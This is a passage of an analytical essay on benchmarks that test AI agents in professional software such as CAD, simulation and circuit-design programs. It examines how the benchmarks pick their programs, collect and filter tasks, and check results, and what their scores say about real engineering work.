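| Mechanical and technical drawing | SolidWorks, AutoCAD | SolidWorks, AutoCAD, FreeCAD and four others | FreeCAD |
| Electronic circuits | Multisim | OrCAD, Altium Designer, EAGLE, KiCad | KiCad |
| Image editing | Photoshop | none | GIMP |
| Spreadsheets | Excel | none | LibreOffice Calc, WPS Spreadsheet |

CUA-World goes furthest, because its rules exclude all paid programs. Aggarwal and colleagues replace Excel with LibreOffice Calc and Chrome with Firefox, for example.

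Licences are the most obvious reason for testing free software. A benchmark is also easier to share, and its results are easier to reproduce, if other researchers can install everything without buying it. CUA-World ran more than 400 environments at once, which would be awkward with software licensed by the seat.

The operating system also affects which programs get tested. In EngiWorld, all ten programs that run on Windows are commercial, while 15 of the 16 on Ubuntu Linux are free. Testing on Windows takes more work. Aggarwal and colleagues had to run a separate server inside the Windows desktop session to pass on clicks and keystrokes, because the usual system calls didn't reliably reach every application. They also changed system settings to suppress welcome screens and licence prompts.

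Finally, the program has to work after being reset to a saved state before every attempt. CUA-World can do this in about three seconds, compared with two to five minutes for a restart, by saving the virtual machine's memory along with its disk. A program that checks its licence online or keeps its files on a company server is much harder to save and restore this way.

A benchmark that includes commercial software may not use the version a firm would. EngiWorld has the simulation program Abaqus in its Learning Edition, which limits model size, and Altium Designer 17, which is about ten years old. Its copy of FreeCAD, version 0.21.2, predates the program's built-in tools for assembling parts.

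There is a good case that it doesn't matter which of several rival programs a benchmark uses. SolidWorks and FreeCAD both build a part from sketches, dimensions and a sequence of operations. Altium Designer and KiCad both turn a circuit diagram into a board layout that has to obey design rules, and Photoshop and GIMP both work with layers and masks. Someone who knows which operations a bracket needs, and in what order, has learned most of what is difficult about modelling it. Employers often accept experience in a rival program for this reason.

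Some evidence supports this view. For tasks that allow either Abaqus or ANSYS, Gao and colleagues tested their checkers on 80 solutions made with the alternative program. The checkers accepted all of them, so both programs could produce equivalent engineering results. *SoftwareGym* (2026) trained an agent on 182 desktop applications that AI had generated for the purpose, with no data from OSWorld's applications. The share of OSWorld tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts rose from 41.39% to 56.97%. If practice in made-up programs helps with real ones, practice in FreeCAD should help with SolidWorks.

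Gym-Anything's training experiment suggests the opposite. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a quarter or half of their 200 programs and compared it with one trained on all of them. The model achieved 65–87% of the fully trained model's improvement on programs in its training set but only 22–27% on the others, so most of the benefit did not carry over. However, the unfamiliar programs were often quite different in type, and the researchers expect that larger models may generalise better.

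EngiWorld shows that results can depend heavily on who picks the program. Four of its design problems exist in two versions. In one, the agent must use specified programs in a specified order and pass files between them. In the other, it starts with no engineering software and can install whatever it likes. Seven models attempted each version of each problem once. All 28 attempts with prescribed programs failed, while 13 of the 28 with a free choice succeeded. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to transferring files between programs, which the free version removes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software itself. But firms usually prescribe the program, and their customers and suppliers expect files that work with their own tools. A good result from an agent that chose its own tools could therefore be a misleading guide to how it would perform at a firm.

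The shared concepts are probably enough to support a broad conclusion, such as that an agent understands how to model a part from dimensions, but not to predict its pass rate in a particular firm's copy of SolidWorks. Menus, scripting commands and file formats differ, and a SolidWorks part exported to a neutral format normally loses the history that makes it easy to change. A new employee would learn the differences over a few weeks, but they could keep slowing down an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one.

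Testing an agent on a free substitute could also overstate or understate its skill with the commercial program. Free programs such as FreeCAD and Blender are open source and can be controlled with Python, so language models may be unusually proficient with them. An agent that writes scripts could therefore do better in the free program than in the commercial one, while an agent that clicks might do worse if the free program has a clumsier interface.

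Aggarwal and colleagues call it an open question how well scores on free programs predict scores on commercial ones. A direct test would have the same agents build the same parts in both kinds of program, with the same checks. EngiWorld includes both SolidWorks and FreeCAD, but its experts chose tasks to suit each program, so a difference in scores could come from either the tasks or the software.

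## How experts' tasks are collected, filtered and counted

Many builders of expert-software benchmarks get their tasks from people in the field, who know what the work involves. But the builders also need tasks that they can set up identically, run hundreds of times and score, and much professional work doesn't meet those requirements.

### From daily work to 338 tasks

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 71 experts to propose tasks from their own daily work for *Workflow-GYM*, a benchmark released in June 2026. Fifty-one worked in industry and 20 were students or trainees. Thirty had more than five years' experience, but 36 had less than three, including at least 16 of those in industry. The group covered 51 professional subfields, so the tasks in many subfields probably reflect one person's daily work.

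Each proposed task had to come from real work and have no published solution that an agent could look up. It also had to require professional software and knowledge of the field, take at least 30 actions, and have an objective test of success. More than 1,000 proposed tasks met all these requirements.

Experts then wrote a complete instruction, the expected result and a click-by-click procedure for each task. An expert validated each task by following the procedure on the virtual machine and confirming that it led to the right result. Senior experts and a language model checked the tasks for missing information, ambiguity and excessive simplicity. Finally, a strong agent attempted each task, and experts checked its run for failures caused by the task itself, such as the wrong software version.

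The finished benchmark has 338 tasks in 56 programs. It isn't clear why about two-thirds of the pool was left out, because tasks that failed validation were supposed to be revised. Some candidates may have cost too much to build. Others may have been too hard to score, in which case the benchmark favours tasks with clear-cut answers more than the four requirements suggest.

The requirement for professional software was also fairly loose. The list includes KiCad for circuit boards and 3D Slicer for medical images, but also HomeBank and Money Manager Ex, which people use for household budgets. In one finance task, the agent opens a cash account with $5,000, enters six expenses from January 2025 and reads off the total. This may well take 30 actions, but most of them would be filling in forms, and an accountant would have no advantage over other users.

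Six models each attempted every task three times. The task counts below follow from the published percentages and add up to 338.

| Field | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 56 | 39.9% | 45.2% | 26.1% |
| Finance and management | 65 | 37.4% | 32.8% | 24.7% |
| Scientific computing | 49 | 32.0% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
| Multimedia and creative work | 41 | 22.0% | 27.6% | 18.1% |
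| Geography and environment | 37 | 27.9% | 25.2% | 16.4% |
| Engineering and design | 90 | 24.4% | 21.5% | 14.4% |
| All fields | 338 | 30.7% | 29.7% | 20.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 30.67%. Kimi K2.6 was one percentage point behind, but it solved 140 tasks at least once in three attempts, to Gemini's 139. Engineering and design had the lowest average score, though Gemini did slightly worse in multimedia. Zhu and colleagues suspect that agents do better with tables and forms than with programs that need continuous adjustment by eye. Scores fell as tasks got longer. Gemini passed 39.3% of tasks with 30 to 44 steps and 21.3% of those with more than 60.

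All six models are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results for a newer one. Today's agents would probably do much better, judging by their progress on the other large benchmark of experts' work.

### Projects that experts had already finished

Sun and colleagues built Agents' Last Exam from completed projects, seeking work that had taken an expert days or weeks. They make the bold claim that an agent that passes demonstrates readiness for sustained, valuable work in the profession.

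Turning a specialist's project into a task takes five steps. An advisory committee first recruits specialists in each field. A specialist then uploads a past project through a web portal, where AI tools help turn it into a description, input files, a list of software, an expected product and a scoring rule. Reviewers grade the submission much like a conference paper, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers then build the task and test it. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is right, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the agent has enough information to finish.

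Sun and colleagues would, for example, reject "apply a color filter" in the video program DaVinci because it is a single edit. They would accept moving a running cheetah into footage of a race because it involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame, combining the two videos and matching their colors. They would also reject designing a role-playing game with monsters because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept reproducing an existing game in RPGMaker XP because a script can compare the maps and characters with the originals.

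Sun and colleagues counted 1,490 task instances in their June 2026 paper, 960 from outside submissions and 530 commissioned. They had released 150 and were keeping 1,017 private so that developers couldn't train on them. The other 323 were still waiting for the final check.

An instance is one runnable case, and several can share a workflow. One machining workflow has 18 instances, which use different workpieces but the same scoring procedure. An agent that fails one will probably fail many of the others, so the 18 provide less evidence than 18 unrelated tasks would.

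The public tasks form three tiers. Near-Term contains tasks that agents could partly do in June 2026, Full-Spectrum contains one task per subfield, and Last-Exam contains the hardest tasks. The November scores below are from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard.

| Tier | Tasks | Best full pass rate, June 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
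| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All distinct tasks | 152 | 24.0% | 38.2% |

In the hardest tier, the best result rose from one task to six. However, Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the workflows on which most agents scored zero. If they used those results to assign tasks to tiers, a score near zero at launch was almost guaranteed.

Snorkel AI also lists scores for version 1.1, which has a new public set of 122 tasks and no published breakdown by tier. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%.

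### Work that never becomes a task

In a week, a mechanical engineer might ask a customer how much load a bracket will carry, move two holes in an existing part, choose between a cast frame and a welded one, find the current version of a supplier's file, and model a new housing from an agreed sketch. Only modeling the housing would make a good task for Workflow-GYM.

The choice of frame fails because it has no single right answer. Zhu and colleagues want a unique, automatically verifiable success criterion so that scoring is reliable and doesn't need a person. Sun and colleagues add that human grading is expensive. They also avoid asking a language model for a general opinion, because its standards can change with each release and it may not tell a correct result from a nearly correct one.

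These are good reasons, but they favour tasks that involve reproducing something or choosing from a list. Rebuilding the role-playing game takes real skill with the software, but someone else has already designed the game. In a radiology task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent sees nine chest X-rays on which two readers have each drawn a box around a possible collapsed area of lung, and it picks the better box for each X-ray. People who curate medical datasets do exactly this, but a radiologist seeing a new patient would first have to notice that something was wrong.

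A sample FreeCAD task in Workflow-GYM is even more closed. The agent makes a 60 by 40 mm block, 16 mm high, with a centered 30 by 20 mm step on top, 6 mm high, and reports the volume and surface area. The dimensions in the instruction determine both answers, 42,000 cubic millimetres and 8,600 square millimetres. The decisions that would interest an engineer, such as why the part has a step and how closely it must fit its neighbour, have been made before the task starts.

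Monday's question to the customer fails the requirement that instructions be self-contained. If the instruction contains everything the agent needs, a failure is the agent's fault and not the task writer's, which makes the score easier to interpret. But the agent then never has to find out what is wanted. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, call this dimension openness, meaning how much of the relevant information and rules someone specifies in advance and how much the agent must discover as it works. Workflow-GYM's tasks are near the closed end, and validation makes them more closed, because the experts remove any ambiguity that the trial agent exposes. A more open task can still have a scorable result, as in OSWorld 2.0, where the expenses task leaves the agent to find the rules and amounts.

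The supplier's file fails because Zhu and colleagues put the right files in place before the agent starts. They also open the program and remove logins, so that every agent starts from the same state. Removing logins seems harmless, since typing a password has little to do with engineering, but preparing the files removes more of the engineer's work. In a mold-flow task from Agents' Last Exam, which simulates molten plastic filling a mold, the agent receives a model already divided into a mesh, a file of process settings and a template listing every result to report. A simulation engineer would often have to build the mesh and choose the settings, and a bad mesh or bad settings can spoil the results.

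Moving the two holes takes too few actions. A minimum of 30 keeps out trivial tasks like those in the lowest level of ProSoftArena, but the number of actions is only a rough proxy for difficulty. An experienced engineer may notice, without touching the mouse, that a wall is too thin to mold properly, while a beginner can take 50 clicks to enter dimensions. The rule against published solutions stops an agent from passing by recalling a tutorial, but professionals routinely follow published procedures, and an employer would want to know whether an agent can do the same.

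### Tasks written by a language model

Expert tasks are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers have a model write them. In *WindowsWorld*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 descriptions of 16 professional roles, including an accountant and a software engineer, with their daily routines and the programs they use, and the model proposed tasks for each role. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and dead web links and tidied up the scoring criteria. Four human annotators then rejected tasks that were ambiguous, needed subjective scoring, or relied on proprietary software or online services they couldn't get. A model then produced the spreadsheets, documents and code files for the remaining tasks.

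The result is 181 tasks in 17 common programs, and about 78% of the tasks involve at least two programs. Excel appears in 73 tasks, the email program Thunderbird in 72 and Chrome in 70. None of the programs is for CAD or chemistry. Even for feasible tasks at the hardest level, the shortest solutions average 27.8 actions, fewer than Workflow-GYM's minimum. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, passed about 20% of the tasks. A model of the same name came last of the six on Workflow-GYM, with 7.9%.

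A language model can write tasks from a description of an accountant, but the description doesn't include the odd jobs and exceptions that an accountant would remember from last week. The annotators wouldn't catch this, because they rejected tasks over clarity, scoring and access, and a task could pass on all three without resembling anything an accountant does. Only people in the professions described could confirm Li and colleagues' claim that the roles make the tasks reflect authentic professional routines.

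WindowsWorld keeps some impossible tasks, which the expert pipelines tend to remove. A file may be missing, a link may be dead or a page may require an account. The agent passes by recognising that it can't complete the task, which is a useful habit in an office.

### How exams for people get their questions

If Agents' Last Exam is an exam for a profession, it can be compared with the ones people take, which usually begin with a job analysis. Investigators interview and observe practitioners to list the tasks and knowledge the job involves, then survey a larger group on how often each one comes up and how much it matters. A committee uses the ratings to write a blueprint that sets the share of questions for each topic. After that, experts write questions to fit the blueprint.

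The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which develops the licensing exams for engineers in the United States, surveys practising engineers every several years and uses the results to revise the exam's specifications. The survey is called a professional activities and knowledge study.

An exam blueprint can make one type of task essential to passing. In a long-used version of the associate-level SolidWorks exam, a CAD certification, three drafting questions are worth 5 points each, seven part-modelling questions 15 each, and four assembly questions 30 each. Candidates need 165 of the 240 points to pass, and someone who answers everything except the assembly questions gets only 120. Only a job analysis could establish whether assembly also makes up half of a beginner's work.

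Agents' Last Exam and Workflow-GYM instead start with whatever suitable tasks experts propose, and the resulting mix of tasks can change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent passes 60% of modelling tasks, 20% of drawing revisions and no assembly repairs. If a benchmark contains those tasks in the ratio 80:10:10, the agent scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 50%. If an engineer's actual work divides 30:40:30, the same agent would complete 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 26% of it.

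There is also a simple way to check tasks that already exist. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed asking a panel of people who know the job whether the skill each item measures is essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio for an item is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *N* is the size of the panel and *n* is the number who answer "essential". The ratio runs from −1, when nobody says so, through 0, when half the panel does, to 1, when everyone agrees.

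Suppose ten mechanical engineers rate two CAD tasks. Nine rate the first, changing a part after a supplier moves a mounting hole, as essential, so its ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. Four rate the second, engraving a logo, as essential, which gives −0.2. Lawshe's minimum for a panel of ten is 0.62, so only the first task is kept. Eight votes would give 0.6, just below the minimum. The minimum is this high because if all ten voted by coin toss, a task would get eight or more "essential" votes about 5.5% of the time, but nine or more only about 1%.

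Lawshe's ratio can't detect missing tasks, so a job analysis has to come first. A panel could rate all 90 engineering tasks in Workflow-GYM as essential even though none of them involves asking customers questions.

None of Workflow-GYM, Agents' Last Exam and WindowsWorld reports importance ratings or a content validity ratio, and no other computer-use benchmark seems to either. Sun and colleagues come closest, using documents, language models and expert review to describe the roles, inputs and products in each subfield, then organising families of tasks around those descriptions. The manufacturing description, for instance, covers work from planning a part's route through the factory to inspecting the finished piece, but not how often each kind of work occurs or how many tasks it should get. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, the current public set has 19 tasks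 in business and finance, 16 in engineering and two in law, and nothing published links those numbers to the amount or importance of the work.

Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to get. O*NET already has survey ratings of how important and how frequent each task is for most occupations. If ten practitioners rated each of Workflow-GYM's 338 tasks, at a minute per rating, the ratings would take about 56 hours in total, which seems modest next to the work of writing a click-by-click procedure for every task.

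Benchmark designers often want to compare agents or track progress, and the exact mix of tasks matters less for those purposes. Professional exams are also narrow, so licensing boards in most US states require engineers to have about four years of experience as well. An agent that passed a benchmark would have only the equivalent of the exam.

### When ten tasks out of ten fail

In the ProSoftArena preprint, every agent failed all ten cross-program tasks. If these were a random sample of such work, an agent with a true pass rate of *p* would fail all ten with probability (1 − *p*)^10. The exact 95% interval for zero passes runs from 0 up to the value of *p* at which this probability is 2.5%:

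*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

An agent that could do nearly a third of such tasks might still fail all ten through bad luck. With the 20 tasks of the conference version, the upper limit on the success rate drops to 17%, and getting it below 5% would take 72 tasks with no passes. Testing more agents on the same ten tasks doesn't help much, because if those tasks are unusually hard, they are hard for every agent.

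The same calculation gives a range of 6% to 31% for Claude Opus 5.5's six passes in the 38 Last-Exam tasks. Workflow-GYM's scores are more precise, but less so than 1,014 attempts per model might suggest, because each model made three attempts at each of 338 tasks. If the attempts at a task were independent, the margin of error on Gemini's 30.67% would be 2.8 points. If an agent always got the same result on all three attempts at a task, it would be 4.9 points. The actual margin is probably in between, so the one-point gap between Gemini and Kimi is weak evidence of a real difference.

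The same agent's score can also change when the tasks change. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, at 34.2% on the first public set of Agents' Last Exam and 42.6% on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 38.2% to 43.4%. With sets of 152 and 122 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance, or the new set could be slightly easier. Either way, comparing a June score on the old set with a November score on the new one would overstate how much agents had improved.

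None of these task sets is a random sample, though. Experts offer projects that they can explain, still have the files for and, presumably, have their employers' permission to share. The designers then filter the submissions. The public part of Agents' Last Exam is not a random sample of the full pool either, because it contains the entire hardest tier. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on both, its pass rates by field were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.89), so the public tasks are a good guide to which fields are harder. But the agent passed a larger share of the full pool, so the public tasks are a poorer guide to the overall pass rate.

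Adding tasks from the same pipeline would narrow the interval without correcting this kind of error. A single firm, however, could randomly sample its own work. It could list every job its engineers closed last year, including two-click changes and unclear requests that required a call to the customer, and draw 100. A script couldn't check the answers to some of those jobs, so the firm would have to pay engineers to judge them.

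## Engineering: drawing parts, simulating them and laying out circuits

If a firm sampled its engineers' work in this way, much of the sample would probably be conversation. Benchmark designers have built tasks from CAD and simulation, the parts of engineering that outsiders can picture most easily. A few researchers have tried to measure how much of the job CAD and simulation take up.

### Where the working week goes

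Robinson (2005), in *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology*, gave ten junior designers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce a handheld computer that sounded an alarm at random times. At each alarm, the designer recorded what they were doing, so the results don't depend on memory. Robinson collected 214 answers over five working days.

| What the designer was doing | Share of answers |
|---|---|
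| Creating geometry, alone | 19.6% |
| Analysis, alone | 8.4% |
| Other technical work, alone | 9.8% |
| Unplanned discussion | 24.3% |
| Scheduled meeting | 20.1% |
| Reports, administration, searching for information and everything else | 17.8% |

Most of the geometry was in CAD, which comes to about 17% of working time. Robinson was testing the method and considers the data too limited for real findings. The margin of error on the 17% would be 5 points if the answers were independent, but it is wider because they came from only ten people. However, an older study that Robinson reviews is consistent with this result. In 1993, Hales observed 27 designers on one project and found that they spent 47% of their time on the recognised steps of the design process.

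*Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering Graduates* (Trevelyan and Tilli, 2008) surveyed engineers in their first year of work. They estimated that they spent about 60% of their time interacting with other people, in person, by telephone or through documents. These estimates are from memory, and the definition of interaction is broad because it includes writing reports.

In earlier interviews with practising engineers, Trevelyan had counted how often they described each aspect of their work. Coordinating and working with other people came first, with 27% of the references, followed by managing projects and operations, checking and testing, and then technical work such as problem-solving. These figures show how often engineers talked about each aspect, not how much time they spent on it. None of them named coordination as part of the job, but they told stories about coordinating, such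 as finding out which temporary supports a construction site would need, since drawings seldom show them, and getting them delivered on the right day.

Trevelyan (2010) argues in *Mind the Gaps* that universities teach engineering as technical problem-solving and design, a model that can't explain why engineers spend so much time with other people. Engineering benchmarks follow the same model and leave out this interaction, so at best they sample the roughly one-third of the week that Robinson's designers spent working alone on technical tasks.

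### Rebuilding a known part

The largest test in commercial CAD programs is ComCADBench, which Ai and colleagues released with *ComAct* in July 2026. Its 1,000 tasks in SolidWorks, Inventor and AutoCAD cover modelling, sketching, editing, assembly, engineering drawings, calculating properties such as mass, and finding parts that overlap. In 600 of them, the agent has to do two of these in a row, such as modelling a part and then producing its drawing.

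In most of the tasks, the agent models something someone else designed, as with the syringe in ProSoftArena. The designs come mainly from three public datasets. For two of these, GPT-5 turned the recorded geometry into written instructions.

Agents that worked by clicking scored 0% in every category, while those that wrote scripts did much better, especially with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table gives results for seven of the ten groups of tasks. ComActor, a small model that Ai and colleagues trained for this kind of work, had no examples in its prompt.

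| Task | GPT-5, with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | ComActor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a part (SolidWorks) | 36% | 74% | 81% |
| Assemble parts (Inventor) | 56% | 55% | 88% |
| Draw a 2D sketch (AutoCAD) | 58% | 88% | 86% |
| Model, then edit (SolidWorks) | 40% | 77% | 75% |
| Model, then make a drawing (SolidWorks) | 43% | 22% | 61% |
| Model, then calculate mass properties (SolidWorks) | 40% | 51% | 58% |
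| Assemble, then find overlaps (Inventor) | 42% | 34% | 80% |

The paper describes ComActor's success rate on the two-part tasks as consistently above 80%, but the results it reports range from 58% to 87%. ComActor also trained on designs from the same three datasets, which probably accounts for some of its lead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are old models as of December 2026, so current agents may well do better.

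The checker scores only the finished shape of a part. It scatters points over the surfaces of the agent's model and the reference model, scales both, and calculates the Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point is from the nearest point on the other surface. The part passes if the distance is 0.001 or less.

### The bracket that breaks when it gets wider

SolidWorks parts are parametric, meaning they update when someone changes a dimension. Engineers use "design intent" to mean the rules that should still hold after the change, such as a hole staying in the middle of a plate. Two models can have the same shape but follow different rules.

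Suppose a flat bracket is 100 mm wide, 60 mm high and 6 mm thick, with two 8 mm holes at mid-height, each centred 15 mm from the nearest side. Measured from the left edge, the holes are at 15 mm and 85 mm. Anna fixes the right-hand hole at 15 mm from the right edge, while Ben fixes it at 85 mm from the left edge. Their brackets look identical and have the same volume:

100 × 60 × 6 − 2 × π × 4² × 6 ≈ 35,397 mm³

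A month later, a colleague widens the plate to 120 mm. In Anna's model, the right-hand hole moves to 105 mm and stays 15 mm from the edge. In Ben's, it stays at 85 mm, 35 mm from the edge, and no longer lines up with the hole in the wider frame behind it. Both brackets have a volume of 42,597 mm³, so checking the volume still wouldn't reveal the problem.

Ben's model is right in some situations. If the holes hold a motor whose mounting holes are 70 mm apart, the spacing must not change, and Anna's model fails. If the motor also has to sit in the middle of the plate, both models fail, because the holes should move to 25 mm and 95 mm. An engineer can't tell which rule is right from the original bracket's dimensions, and would look at the rest of the assembly or ask someone.

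Testing for this would be fairly simple. A checker could open the agent's file, change the width to 120 mm, rebuild the part and measure where the holes are. The task designer would have to choose the rule in advance and give the agent a way to learn it.

ComCADBench's checkers compare only the final geometry of parts and assemblies. The editing tasks come closer to testing design intent, but an agent can still pass them by widening a plate and then moving its hole separately, a step that a well-built CAD model would make unnecessary.

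The comparison may not even detect a misplaced hole. The usual version of the Chamfer distance adds the average squared distances in both directions. If Ai and colleagues used that version and scaled the longest side to 1, Ben's widened bracket would differ from Anna's by about 0.000006, less than a hundredth of the limit. A plate with no holes at all would also pass. Holes make up little of a bracket's surface, even though bolts have to fit through them.

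BenchCAD, a collection of 17,900 parts in 106 families, also tests whether models can edit the programs that generate parts, but its score is again based on final geometry. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. For the two widened brackets, this gives 98.6%.

Parametric CAD Bench, a project started by the company gNucleus AI, measures whether agents can produce editable FreeCAD models from written descriptions, according to hodgesj in *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*. This is more relevant than comparing shapes, but Anna's and Ben's models are both editable, so a test of design intent also has to check what happens after an edit.

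Dong and colleagues warn that an agent using professional software can produce plausible output that later work cannot build on, and note that almost no benchmark tests whether professionals would accept the result. Several of them also wrote a manuscript on CADWorld, a benchmark of long CAD tasks that require precision and spatial reasoning. No CADWorld scores appear to be public yet.

### Will the bracket hold?

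Simulation programs calculate how a part bends, heats up or vibrates before anyone makes it. Running the solver takes one click, but the engineer first has to decide what to simulate.

Suppose someone clamps the original steel bracket along one of its short sides and hangs a load of 300 newtons (about 30 kg) from the other, 100 mm away. Leaving out the holes, the greatest bending stress is

6 × 300 × 100 / (60 × 6²) ≈ 83 MPa

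An ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 MPa, so the bracket has a safety factor of three. But if the machine it carries jolts when it starts and briefly triples the load, the stress reaches 250 MPa, leaving no margin. An engineer would simulate both loads with the same clicks on the same bracket, but needs to know how the machine behaves to choose the right load.

Choosing the mesh, the grid of small elements into which the program divides the part, also takes judgment. A coarse mesh can miss the peak in stress at the edge of a hole. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, so the highest reported stress may be meaningless. Finally, someone has to decide how much safety margin is enough, which depends on what happens if the bracket breaks.

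The benchmark GUI-EDA mainly tests the operation of such programs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using GUI Agent for Electronic Design Automation*, built it from requirements in real project documents, such as keeping a heat sink below 45 °C. Ten senior engineers took these requirements, chose one of five simulation programs, set the parameters and ran the simulation. When the result met the requirement, the engineer chose the screenshot from the most informative moment of the session as a test item.

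In each of the 2,082 items, the agent gets a screenshot and the immediate goal, describes the next step in five to ten words, and gives the position of a single click. An engineer has therefore chosen the program and planned the simulation before the agent sees anything. The mold-flow task in Agents' Last Exam is longer but also leaves out some of these decisions.

| Who clicked | Correct clicks |
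|---|---|
| EDAgent, built by Li and colleagues | 59.8% |
| "Human experts" | 45.9% |
| Aguvis-7B, the best existing agent | 39.4% |
| Undergraduates | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% |

The "experts" were five PhD students, two of them in computer science, and their score is the share of items on which at least three of the five clicked in the right place. Beating them doesn't show that an agent would beat an engineer who uses the program every day. According to the paper, EDAgent's largest lead is on the thermal program ICEPAK, but in its results the students score higher there, on both full screenshots (46% to 30%) and cropped ones (48% to 45%). The agents all date from July 2025 or earlier.

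Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best model at describing the next step, scoring 76.6%, but it seldom found the right place to click. Li and colleagues compared how the models ranked on different groups of items. Rankings for descriptions were similar across two programs when the physics was the same (a correlation of 0.89 for electromagnetics), but the correlation between optics and mechanics within a single program was only 0.38. Rankings for clicks showed the reverse pattern, depending more on the program than on the physics. Knowing the physics and knowing where to click therefore look like separate abilities, and EDAgent's claim to have beaten the students is based on the second.

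Li and colleagues also had ten of the designs made as real components, five based on a correct click and five on a wrong one. All five with the correct click met their requirement, and the other five missed it by more than 10%. If the clicks had no effect, this split would occur by chance once in 252 times. This evidence is welcome because few benchmark builders check their scores against anything physical. It shows that one wrong setting can make a component miss its requirement. But each item is one step in a session that an engineer planned, so the result does not show that an agent that clicks correctly could design a component.

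### Four small edits in KiCad

Electronic engineers use KiCad to draw a circuit's schematic, which records the components and their connections, and then to lay out the circuit on a board. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* report describes 25 schematic tasks, each written by a practising electrical engineer and reviewed by another. Snorkel AI sells data and practice environments for training computer-use agents, so it benefits if agents appear to need more training.

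Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks, apart from one run by the smaller Haiku 4.5. The engineers aimed for tasks they could finish in about 50 steps, and the agent had 150. It passed four tasks, all of which involved editing one component of an existing schematic. In one it changed the value of a capacitor, and in another it replaced a 9-volt supply symbol with a 5-volt one. The agent failed all 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch.

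Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 21%, so the zero is less precise than it looks. The contrast with the edits is still informative because of how the runs failed. The agent often opened the board editor instead of the schematic editor and needed 25 to 70 steps to recover. It zoomed in and out looking for components it had lost. In the 16 runs that reached the step limit, it never finished the wiring. Two runs with a limit of 500 steps also failed.

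Snorkel AI attributes 40% of the errors to planning, 41% to perception and navigation, and only 11% to gaps in knowledge of electronics. Some of the failures may not be the agent's fault. In one, it typed a resistor's value as "2.80kOhm" instead of "2.8k", which an engineer would read as the same value. In another, it chose a resistor assuming that the LT3010 voltage regulator has a reference voltage of 1.24 volts, while Snorkel AI gives the correct figure as 0.808. The manufacturer's data sheet gives 1.275 volts, so unless the task specified its own value, the agent's figure was closer than Snorkel AI's.

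Snorkel AI presents the results as showing how agents perform in mid-2026, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. The company has announced runs with other frontier models, and their results could be quite different.

A finished schematic is also an early stage of the work. Chip designers turn a description of the circuit into logic gates, place the gates, route the connections and adjust the timing, often going back a stage. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) treats this process as a series of handoffs, each of which must give the next user something they can work with. A correct design can still fail at a handoff because the timing constraints file that comes with it is out of date. Ben's bracket had the same problem, since its shape was right but the file caused trouble for the next person.

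Deng (2026) tested agents on a series of stages like this. Using commercial tools, they had to take PicoRV32, a small processor, from a description in code to the layout a factory would use, for two target speeds. The measures include how many stages an agent completes, how good the final design is and the cost. This is closer to an engineer's responsibility than 25 separate schematics, though the agents are still given the processor's design and the targets.

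### If it can't model a bracket

A defender of these benchmarks could accept all this and reply that modelling is a necessary part of the job, so low scores are still informative, as they were on ProSoftArena, even if high scores aren't.

This is right if the agent failed because it couldn't model the part. GPT-5 scored 0% on ComCADBench by clicking but averaged 43.5% over the ten groups of tasks with scripts and a few examples, so its failure by clicking was mostly not a modelling failure. The KiCad failures are ambiguous for a similar reason, because an agent that gets lost between two editors never gets to show whether it can design the circuit.

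Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on engineering drawings is better evidence of a weakness. Its scripts ran without errors on 69% of those tasks, but it passed only 22%. To pass, it had to produce a correct part and include all the required views and annotations. Because it worked through scripts, clicking errors can't explain the failures. A workshop can't make a part from a drawing with a missing dimension, so a firm would have good reason to check that agent's drawings before using them.

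How much such a failure matters to the firm depends on how it divides the work. Many engineers leave most of the modelling to CAD technicians and spend their time on requirements, loads and reviews, so even human engineers don't strictly need the skill. If an agent did all the CAD modelling for Robinson's ten designers perfectly, and nobody had to check it, each would save about 17% of the week and could do roughly 1.2 times as much work. An agent that modelled badly but noticed that the motor's mounting holes no longer matched the bracket might save them more time, but it would earn no credit for this on any of these benchmarks.

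## Chemistry: drawing structures, viewing molecules and running instruments

Chemists use separate programs to draw molecules, study them and measure samples, and a benchmark of "chemistry software" may test any of these. They use ChemDraw to draw structures they already know. Molecular viewers such as ChimeraX show a protein or a drug in three dimensions, and modelling programs calculate properties such as a molecule's energy. Instruments have their own control programs, which set the measurement conditions and save the results.

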